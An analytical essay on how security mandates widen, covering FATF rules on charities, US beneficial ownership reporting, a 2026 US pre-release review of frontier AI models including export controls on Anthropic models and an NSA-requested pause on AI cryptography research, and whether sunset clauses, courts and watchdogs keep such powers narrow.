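In 2001 the Financial Action Task Force described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists and told governments to review the laws covering them. Banks concluded that charities working in places such as Syria or Somalia brought a lot of risk and little profit. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American advocacy group, about two thirds of American non-profits that worked abroad reported trouble with their banks, most often delayed transfers. The survey relied on the charities' own accounts, and sanctions caused some of the trouble,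 so it doesn't show how much the task force's standard contributed.

Some governments also used the rules against their critics. In July 2020 Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the records of dozens of journalists and civil society groups, citing terrorist financing. UN human rights experts objected that the office was misusing the law.

In 2016 the task force removed the claim that charities were particularly vulnerable and told governments to concentrate on those actually at risk. In 2021 it began studying the unintended consequences of its standards, and in 2023 it revised the recommendation again to discourage excessive measures. These changes narrowed what the task force asks of governments, but the first took fifteen years, and banks have no duty to reopen charity accounts they have closed.

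### The defence that the channels are the same

Defenders of the wider mandate reply that the added crimes used the same channels as drug money. In their 2019 declaration, the ministers argued that criminals, terrorists and weapons buyers all exploit weaknesses in the same financial system. A bank that already identifies its customers for one purpose can check them for another at little extra cost. If a separate body handled each threat, the bank would have to follow three overlapping sets of rules.

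The argument for extending the rules is convincing for other profitable crimes. Fraudsters and drug traffickers both have to explain where their money came from, and if a rule covered only drug money, a launderer could escape it by claiming the money came from fraud. The argument is less convincing for terrorism, because launderers need to make dirty money look clean, while terrorists may start with a small amount of clean money. According to the FATF's history, planning the September 2001 attacks cost about $500,000. The 9/11 Commission's staff found that the hijackers' banking had looked ordinary, so checks designed for drug money would probably have missed it.

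Extending the rules to virtual assets needed a different justification, because Bitcoin exchanges were a new channel. Defenders reasonably argued that criminals would move to whatever the rules did not cover. But if a mandate can expand to any crime that uses a channel it already covers, and to any channel used by a crime it already covers, it is hard to say where it would have to stop. In April 2026, FATF ministers chose fraud as a particular focus, according to Lokmat Times' *FATF Ministers reiterate commitment to tackle illicit finance through coordinated action* (2026).

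### When the United States stopped asking who owns companies

In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force gave the United States its lowest rating for knowing who really owned American companies. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, which required companies to report their owners to FinCEN. The reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026). The task force raised the US rating that year.

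Business groups sued, and courts blocked the rule several times in late 2024 and early 2025. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against American citizens and companies. On 26 March FinCEN exempted every domestic company, which cut the number of companies covered by more than 99.9%, to about 20,000 foreign ones.

FinCEN made the exemption from beneficial ownership reporting permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this "a victory for common sense and American small businesses" in the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The small-business lobby NFIB had campaigned for the deletion with radio and billboard advertisements.

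The law did not change. It lets the Treasury secretary exempt a class of companies if their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to investigators. Bisanz and colleagues describe this power as broad. Officials used the exemption clause to narrow the law without a vote in Congress, much as they had used vague wording to widen export controls. It is doubtful that the reports met the test for exemption, since law enforcement agencies were still asking for them, according to a GAO review described in Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information*.

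The database was barely a year old and most of the 32 million companies had never really had to use it, so poor results cannot explain the reversal. The rule's opponents were numerous and well organised, and they knew exactly what it required of them. By contrast, most bank customers never learn that a bank has filed a report on them, and banks are not allowed to tell them about a suspicious activity report. That may be why the older reporting requirements have lasted much longer.

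FinCEN has also pulled back elsewhere, putting rules for investment advisers on hold until 2028. In November 2026 it withdrew a 2020 plan to lower the threshold for keeping records of some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250 (EconoTimes, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*, 2026). Later that month it proposed that banks should no longer have to recheck a business customer's owners each time the customer opens another account. FinCEN estimates that businesses open about 5.46 million such accounts a year, according to an investment newsletter (Gayed, *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, 2026). The same administration had lowered the cash threshold along the Mexican border, so it was reducing scrutiny selectively.

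On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to restore the ownership rule. The Oregon Department of Justice argues in *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) that the exemption makes the law nearly useless and harms state investigations. The states also want the court to stop FinCEN from deleting ownership records, but it is unclear whether the deletion has already begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). If the states win after FinCEN has deleted the records, the court can reinstate the duty to report, but millions of companies would have to file again.

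## The US review of frontier AI models in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the American government began reviewing frontier AI models, the most capable ones, before their release. This review is the closest existing test of how a narrow AI mandate develops. It initially covered only AI-assisted hacking, and its founding text is public, so later steps can be compared with it. Unlike an AI custodian, the agencies involved did not get exclusive control over anything.

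### The order of 2 June

In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. President Trump was due to sign an order in response on 21 May, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The May draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with selected partners. The order he signed on 2 June narrowed that mandate to a maximum of 30 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis.

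The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA's director and White House advisers. Developers may ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will use it early to protect critical infrastructure.

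All of this is voluntary, and the order sets no penalty for a developer that refuses. It gives officials no say over when a model goes on public sale, and it states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

That disclaimer offers limited protection. It covers only one section of the order, and a later clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence under export law without breaching the order, and a company could not use the disclaimer as grounds to sue.

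The review is narrow. It covers a model that could help somebody make a pathogen only if the model is also good at hacking. But the threshold for hacking ability is secret, so officials could lower it without outsiders noticing. Even if they leave it alone, more models will exceed it as AI improves, much as inflation pushes more cash transactions over the fixed $10,000 reporting threshold.

The order also changed which part of government leads on testing. In 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the industry's main contact for tests of commercial models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose civilian predecessor Congress chose over the NSA for computer security in 1987. Under the 2026 order, the NSA decides what is covered, and the institute is only consulted through the commerce secretary.

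There is no public evidence that the NSA asked for this role. It may have been chosen for its expertise. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for weaknesses. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order voluntary in form but thought the classified tests and the review period together amounted to significant new institutions.

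### The letter to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States and companies incorporated in other countries. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, probably because an online service cannot quickly check its customers' citizenship.

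The department did not publish the letter or its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Anthropic said officials were worried about a reported "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safety controls. The company considered the flaws minor and said other models shared them. The article notes that Commerce had regularly sent such letters about chips, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

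Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. The first was section 744.22, the 2021 rule on goods for military intelligence bodies in China, Russia and a few other countries, but the letter did not identify any military intelligence use of the models, and it covered all foreigners. The second was a provision of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

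Neither provision establishes that letting someone use a model is an export. The regulations treat some transfers inside the United States as "deemed exports", but only when technology or source code is "released". If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague, for example, that may count as an export to China. Someone using Fable sees the model's answers but not its code or weights. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

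The department's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which a developer asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If foreign companies can copy a model's abilities this way, access to the model may amount to access to the technology. The Harvard essay objects that the same argument should apply to ordinary software. A programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the regulations expressly exclude that version from the deemed-export rule.

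Other legal theories have problems too. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein suggested that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. That would avoid the question of release, since users plainly receive the answers. But Commerce's letter required a licence for the models and did not mention particular answers. Commerce could have used the Biden administration's control-list entry for model weights, but the Trump administration had already disowned the rule that created it. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it exempts "informational materials", and the Treasury administers it. Commerce's regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, which could have given Anthropic a defence.

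Legion Legaltech sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that using a model over the internet is not a release of technology, and that the models are informational materials. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. That probably weakened the suit, because judges usually decline to rule on a restriction that has ended. They sometimes make an exception if officials could easily impose it again. No ruling has come to light, and Commerce's reading of the law remains untested.

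Unlike the 2022 letters to chipmakers, this letter does not seem to have been followed by a general rule. When Commerce revised its AI rules in November, it removed the old control on model weights.

### OpenAI's limited release

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone that day, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for customers. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

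The June order did not provide for this delay. It described giving the government access to a model before trusted partners got it, but OpenAI was holding a model back from the public after partners had it. The voluntary framework the order called for did not yet exist. OpenAI agreed to the request, so no official had to claim a legal power to delay the launch.

The letter to Anthropic may have made it harder for OpenAI to refuse. Suppose OpenAI thought refusing might bring an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's, and that a day of shutdown would cost as much as a day of delay. Accepting a 12-day delay would then be cheaper only if the chance of a shutdown exceeded two thirds. But turning off a model that customers already rely on probably costs more than launching it late. If each day of shutdown costs four times as much as a day of delay, a chance of more than one in six is enough. An agency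 that has used a compulsory power once may therefore be able to get its way later by asking, even if most companies expect it not to use the power again.

OpenAI may also have agreed because it thought the request was reasonable or because it wanted good relations with a large customer, but its public statements do not show which.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, and it was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. In the Center for American Progress article *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026) lists questions that outsiders still could not answer in October: which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

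According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large AI companies were shown the rules in advance, but open-source developers were mostly left out. Companies that know what officials look for can prepare for it, which gives them an advantage over newcomers who have to guess.

The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is the best evidence that the review has stayed limited, because officials left out many models they could have tried to cover. The exclusion is odd from a safety perspective, since a developer cannot recall an open-weight model and users can strip out its safeguards. It may not last if a freely available model is as good at hacking as the covered ones. Officials could then argue that the exclusion allows evasion, as export regulators did to justify catch-all clauses.

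In October the president gave intelligence officials a bigger role. After AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists consumers and religious organisations among the groups the task force will consult. The task force also includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. Clayton, whose office oversees the NSA, usually deals with foreign threats, but he now coordinates policy on a technology that affects most of the economy.

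### What the NSA wants and what CAISI publishes

The NSA's deputy director has said that the agency wants access to "all the models". This is weak evidence that the NSA wants a wider mandate to supervise the industry, because "access" may only mean use. An agency that intercepts and translates foreign communications has good reasons to want every capable model as a tool, and it would need contracts to get them, not authority over their makers.

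The two kinds of access can still overlap. An agency that tests how well an unreleased model can break into computers also learns whether the model could help with the agency's own break-ins. The June order requires restrictions on how the government uses the models it receives, but leaves the details to the framework. Without a published text of the framework, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA may use what it learns in a review for spying, which would be a new purpose for that information.

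CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing its findings. It still has a role behind the scenes, since developers briefed both it and the NSA on their progress in code-breaking, according to VandeHei. But its reports had let outsiders check official claims about particular models, and without them legislators have to rely more on the reviewing agencies' own accounts. It is unclear who decided to stop, and CAISI may have judged that publishing detailed findings about hacking would help hackers.

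### The request to pause cryptography research

The clearest sign that the NSA was pressing for more came in cryptography, its oldest subject. In July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Over the following months, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making much faster progress on such problems than they had expected.

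Officials then asked the companies to stop. Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that all three had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by Geo News, 2026). One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's reportedly nearly stopped in November. VandeHei also reported the request but was unsure whether every company had complied. On 30 November, Anthropic announced another theoretical attack, this time on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. It may have finished that research before the pause, or the pause may have been narrower than reported.

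On 2 December, the NSA publicly told operators of sensitive systems to move quickly to newer encryption, saying that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). Eight large technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices still fell sharply, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026).

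In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The companies did not mention a pause, but they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which seems to be a polite objection to a pause.

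By then the NSA was considering rules that would last longer than a pause. According to Geo News, it had shown the companies proposals to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, limit what commercial users could ask models to do, and give the agency a first look at significant code-breaking results. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Both accounts could be partly true, since a halt to code-breaking research would not affect most AI development.

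Altman's comments support the view that the government is making the decisions. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do this research and who sees the results, because code-breaking is a "huge national security issue". He is a named source with direct knowledge, though he has reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

A first look at results resembles what the NSA obtained in 1981, when researchers agreed to send it their papers before publication. That arrangement faded because university mathematicians had little to lose by ignoring it. The new one would be much harder to ignore, because it would apply to a few companies that want the government's cooperation whenever they launch a model. Security clearances would go further, because many of the companies' researchers are foreign. One of Reuters' sources said that some could be barred from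 seeing their own work.

The case for the request is strong in the short term. If a company finds a flaw in encryption that banks use, secrecy gives the banks time to replace it. The case weakens the longer the secrecy lasts. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research anyway, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months of work, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If the same gap applied to cryptography and Chinese work continued at full speed, a two-month pause would use up about two thirds of the lead.

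### Coding the steps

The table compares each later step with the June order or, for Commerce, with its existing export rules.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Type | Route | Who pressed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for foreigners to use two Anthropic models | New power and new people covered | Reinterpretation | Commerce, possibly at someone else's request |
| 26 June | OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6 from the public | New power in practice | Voluntary agreement | The government, but the office is unclear |
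| 30 June | Commerce lifts the licence requirement | Contraction | Withdrawal of the controls | Unclear |
| August | Framework reportedly excludes open-weight models | Limit on who is covered | Unpublished framework | Unclear |
| 4 October | Intelligence director put in charge of AI task force | New subject matter | Presidential announcement | The president |
| Unclear | CAISI reportedly stops publishing findings | Contraction | Unclear | Unclear |
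| By October | Companies reportedly asked to pause cryptography research | New power in practice | Informal request | The NSA |
| December | NSA considers clearances and a first look at results | New powers, if adopted | Undecided | The NSA |

Four steps widened what the government does, not counting the December proposals. Congress voted on none of them, and the president did not amend his order. In two of the four, companies agreed to officials' requests, so nobody needed to reinterpret a law. Both sides can easily deny such agreements, and courts have nothing to review.

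The cryptography request is the only one of the four that the evidence traces to the NSA, and it came after the companies had reported a real danger. The president set up the task force. For the other two, the public evidence does not show whether the agencies or the White House acted first. Lutnick's department, which had only a consulting role in the June order, may have sent the letter to Anthropic to expand its authority, but the president may also have wanted it sent, since Lutnick is a member of his cabinet.

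The disclaimer of licensing did not prevent a licence requirement, which followed less than two weeks later. Six months is too short to test for a ratchet effect, because that depends on which powers governments keep after a danger has passed, and AI models were becoming more capable throughout the period. Some of the widening may have been a response to the growing threat. The period also covers only one administration, which was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, which led some observers to suspect that the June letter was aimed at the company as much as at its models. A different president might have used the same powers less, or made the voluntary framework public.

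### A licensing system or a voluntary scheme

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". Officials decide, without a law from Congress, which standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. The think tank's main worry is that a president could abuse this system, for example by giving early access to his own party's national committee and denying it to the other party's, or by holding back a model to help a competitor in which his family had invested. It does not allege that either has happened. It also concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and review by judges.

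Critics on the right have joined those on the left in asking the White House to publish the framework. People who distrust regulation have their own reason to object to the secrecy, because established companies that know the rules gain an advantage over competitors that do not.

The government can reply that the order created no duty to submit a model and that the companies joined willingly. It can also describe the June letter as a short emergency measure under a separate law, which Commerce ended in less than three weeks. The general release of GPT-5.6 was delayed by about two weeks, which is modest if the review found anything worth fixing. VandeHei, whose report compares the NSA's work to a secret regulatory regime, still calls that work "smart, proactive thinking".

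VandeHei also writes in that report that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which is the most serious claim against the government's account. He does not name the models or a source. He may mean the two Anthropic models and GPT-5.6, in which case the claim adds little to what was already public. If he means others, officials have been blocking releases in secret, and the scheme would be hard to call voluntary.

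The meaning of "voluntary" has also become less clear since the order. On 5 December Clayton said it was critical that the companies act responsibly, "as they committed" to do in the White House accord, treating a voluntary promise as one the government could hold them to.

The critics' weakest claim is that the government punished a company for refusing to comply. The letter to Anthropic concerned a reported jailbreak, not a refusal to take part in the framework, which did not yet exist. It would be easier to tell whether the scheme is voluntary or a form of licensing if a developer released a covered model without offering it for review. The scheme would look voluntary if officials did nothing, and like licensing if they sent another letter. No company seems to have tried this so far.

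## Whether legal limits keep a mandate narrow

The June 2026 order on AI disclaimed any licensing requirement but also barred anyone from enforcing that disclaimer in court. Some people would call this a drafting failure. They think mandates widen because legislators write weak limits and don't check on them, so better laws and stronger oversight can prevent it. The ACLU's *The National Security State* argues that lawmakers who expect agencies to expand can write tight controls in advance. It also argues that security agencies need closer supervision than a housing department because they can choose which secrets to release, but that they usually get less.

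### Expiry dates

A sunset clause makes a power expire on a set date unless legislators vote to keep it. When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001, it set 16 sections to expire on 31 December 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in March 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*. The 2006 law also added some checks on the remaining two, but extended police wiretap powers to more than 20 federal crimes.

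One of the two was section 215, on business records. Edward Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, lists eight extensions of it between 2005 and 2019, one of them inside a defence spending act. Congress also kept renewing a "lone wolf" power to wiretap foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group, although the Justice Department admitted in 2009 that it had never used it. The renewals of 2010 and 2011 changed little, because many legislators did not know how the government was using section 215. After Edward Snowden's leak, opponents used the 2015 deadline to end the bulk collection of phone records. A deadline seems to help only when legislators know how the government is using the power they are asked to renew.

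Section 215 expired in March 2020, though Congress had not decided to end it. The Senate passed a renewal with reforms that May and sent it back to the House, as Holland & Knight's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* describes. President Trump then threatened a veto, and the two chambers never agreed on a bill. The law reverted to its October 2001 text, which covers the records of only four kinds of business, such as hotels and vehicle rental firms, and requires specific facts linking a person to a foreign power.

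The lapse narrowed the government's powers, but slowly, because the expired version still applies to investigations that began, and offences that took place, before March 2020. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, counts 17 business records orders between 2023 and 2025, all of which relied on the expired version. The government collected about 268,000 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers under the three orders from 2025.

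### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. The act's special court approves the general procedures once a year. Congress created the section in 2008 to replace a law that it had limited to 180 days, and has renewed it several times since. The 2024 renewal both widened and narrowed it, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) sets out:

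- Almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores messages must now help, except for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants.
- Foreign intelligence now includes information about the international drug trade.
- Officials must be able to search the data to vet any foreigner who is applying to travel to the United States.
- Agencies may no longer collect messages that merely mention a target.
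- FBI staff usually need approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search for an American, and may rarely search only for evidence of a crime.

In 2022 the surveillance court enforced a limit in section 702 by ruling that one company did not fit the law's definition of a communications provider. The government then used the bill renewing section 702 to remove that limit. The renewal also covered drug trafficking abroad, which reversed the position the NSA took in 1973, when it gave up monitoring drug calls as law enforcement work. The court approved collection for this purpose in April 2025. The number of targets rose by 20% that year, from 291,824 to 349,823, but it had been rising before, so the new subject may explain only part of the increase.

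The safeguards are harder to attribute to the expiry date. FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news roundup. But ODNI notes that the 2024 law partly codified steps the FBI had already taken. Likewise, the NSA stopped collecting messages that mention a target seven years before Congress banned the practice in 2024. The approaching deadlines may still have encouraged both agencies to act early.

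The model by McCubbins and colleagues may explain why a renewal can either narrow or widen a mandate. Suppose again that the House wants a mandate with a breadth of 30, the Senate 50 and the president 70, and that they have settled on 45. If the mandate is permanent, the House will refuse anything wider than 45. If it is about to expire, the alternative to renewal is 0, and the House would accept anything below 60 rather than nothing. The Senate and the president would also accept 30 rather than nothing. An expiry date therefore lets the House cut the mandate to 30 if it writes the renewal, but the president's allies can widen it to almost 60 if they write it.

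Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU said in States Newsroom's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (2026) that leaving the vote until the last minute, with warnings of terrorist attacks, helps prevent votes on amendments such as a warrant requirement.

### The deadline Congress missed

The 2024 law set the next deadline for 20 April 2026. Congress first passed a ten-day extension. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to extend Section 702 for three more years, with tougher criminal penalties for abuse (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The bill also barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, an unrelated provision that made the bill harder to pass in the Senate (Nextgov, *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension*, 2026).

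Congress settled for extending section 702 by another 45 days. In return, Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the provision, obtained a deal to declassify a secret surveillance court opinion within 15 days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The government had still not published the court's March order by early December.

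Section 702 expired on 12 June, the first time Congress had missed the deadline since 2008. Some members of both parties wanted to narrow the power by requiring warrants, but the talks collapsed mainly over who would supervise it, because Trump had put Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, in temporary charge of the intelligence agencies.

So far the lapse has not stopped the surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain in force until they expire, and companies must keep complying. The current approval lasts until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an order for each target, based on evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Such orders covered about 606 targets in 2025, while section 702 covered roughly 577 times as many. Full expiry would greatly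 reduce the surveillance, which makes it likely that Congress will restore the section in some form.

When a law lapses, the power it granted can also move somewhere with less supervision. Six days before the deadline, the Republican chairmen of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees asked Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Presidents had similarly relied on their own authority after September 2001.

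In November three senior officials asked Congress to restore the section. The leading Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to restore it before the new Congress, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. More than 25 civil society groups opposed adding it to the annual defence bill without a separate debate. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November.

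### Studies of sunset laws

Research on other sunset laws has also found mixed results. Richard Kearney's *Sunset* (1990) surveyed American states that had put expiry dates on whole agencies. Of the 36 states that had adopted such laws, about a dozen had repealed or suspended them. The reviews led to many changes in how agencies worked, but legislatures seldom abolished an important one.

Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams found in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012) that expiry dates had done little to make legislators reconsider security powers. In 2003, for example, the Australian parliament gave its domestic intelligence agency a power to detain people for questioning that would expire after three years. In 2006 it renewed the power for ten years. Parliament abolished the detention power only in 2020, although the agency had never used it.

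None of this shows what legislatures would have done without expiry dates. They might have made the powers permanent from the start, or refused to grant them. A sunset clause can make a drastic power easier to pass, because doubtful legislators can tell themselves it is temporary.

### Courts

An American agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, and a court can stop it from going further. In 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned many evictions under a 1944 law on the spread of disease. The Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021, noting that the law's examples were measures such as fumigation and pest control. In 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Court called the principle behind such rulings the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance to show that Congress clearly granted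 it.

The Court went further in *Loper Bright* (2024), which overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means, though they may consider the agency's view. But the Court accepted that Congress can explicitly leave a matter to an agency's discretion, so a law that lets officials take any "appropriate" measure still gives judges little to enforce.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court enforced a legal limit against a president. Congress had passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 1977 partly to restrain presidents' use of the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Franklin Roosevelt had used to close the banks. In 2025 Trump relied on the 1977 act to impose tariffs on most of the world. The Court ruled by six votes to three that the power to "regulate" imports under the act did not include the power to tax them.

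Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, according to HULR's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, an article in an undergraduate law review. The other three reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. The doctrine may offer less protection against security agencies. Brett Kavanaugh, one of the dissenters, had written in 2025 that the Court had not applied it to national security or foreign policy. The lower courts had let the government keep collecting the tariffs during the appeals, so it used the unlawful power for about a year.

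Importers could sue because they knew what they had paid. People under secret surveillance usually cannot prove that it has affected them, and American courts hear cases only from people who can show a concrete injury, a requirement known as standing. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could only guess that the government was reading their messages. Even plaintiffs with better evidence may lose if the government persuades a judge that the case would expose state secrets.

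Criminal defendants have a better chance of challenging this kind of surveillance, because prosecutors must tell them if evidence came from it. But prosecutors gave notice in only 12 cases between 2023 and 2025, and none of them involved section 702. Agron Hasbajrami, a defendant arrested in 2011, persuaded a federal judge that the government generally needs a warrant to search section 702 data for information about an American resident. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes this as the first ruling of its kind. The judge still allowed the evidence because officials had acted in good faith, and the case is on appeal.

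The surveillance court reviews programmes in advance, without waiting for a plaintiff. It normally hears only the government's side, although the 2024 law requires it to appoint an outside adviser for the yearly section 702 review unless it finds a reason not to. Its review can still block surveillance. In January 2025 it refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique because the bureau had not shown that a foreign power or its agents were using each of the places or facilities it wanted to monitor.

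Judicial review is also slow, and officials can lift a restriction before any judge rules on it, as the Commerce Department did with its controls on Anthropic's models.

### Watchdogs

Inspectors general investigate agencies from the inside, so they can examine secrets that plaintiffs cannot. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general revealed that the FBI had repeatedly misused national security letters, which let it demand records without a judge's approval. The FBI tightened its procedures afterwards.

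The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small independent agency proposed by the 9/11 Commission, reviews counter-terrorism programmes. In 2014 a majority of its members concluded that section 215 did not authorise the phone records programme. The board found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Its report helped reformers in Congress, but it came after the leak, and the board could only give advice.

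A president can also weaken the watchdogs that oversee his agencies. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 inspectors general in one night, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled that the removals were illegal, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors who had sued, because Trump could have given the notice and removed them again. He also removed the oversight board's three Democratic members, which left it with one member and no quorum 15 months before section 702 was due to expire. Two of the three won in a trial court, but an appeals court kept them from returning.

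Oversight can also fail less visibly, when reviewers lack resources or audit requirements expire. The Justice Department's inspector general has warned that the office has limited resources for national security reviews. The 2024 law required audits of every FBI search for an American, but set that requirement to expire within two years of the law's passage.

### Closed lists, budgets and separate inspectors

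A closed list specifies what an agency may cover, and only the legislature can add to it. Federal police, for example, may wiretap only for crimes on a list that Congress first enacted in 1968, and investigators cannot add a crime by reinterpretation. But Congress has approved many additions, including some in 2006, and it can abolish a list altogether. In 2001 it replaced the list of four kinds of business whose records the FBI could demand with the phrase "any tangible things".

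Congress can also limit an agency's spending. In 1984 it barred intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. National Security Council staff then raised money from Saudi Arabia and from secret arms sales to Iran, and some officials argued that the ban did not apply to the council. A cap on spending works poorly if an agency or its allies can find other money. It also does little to restrain a regulator such as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which extended its export controls with almost no extra staff for writing rules and reviewing licences.

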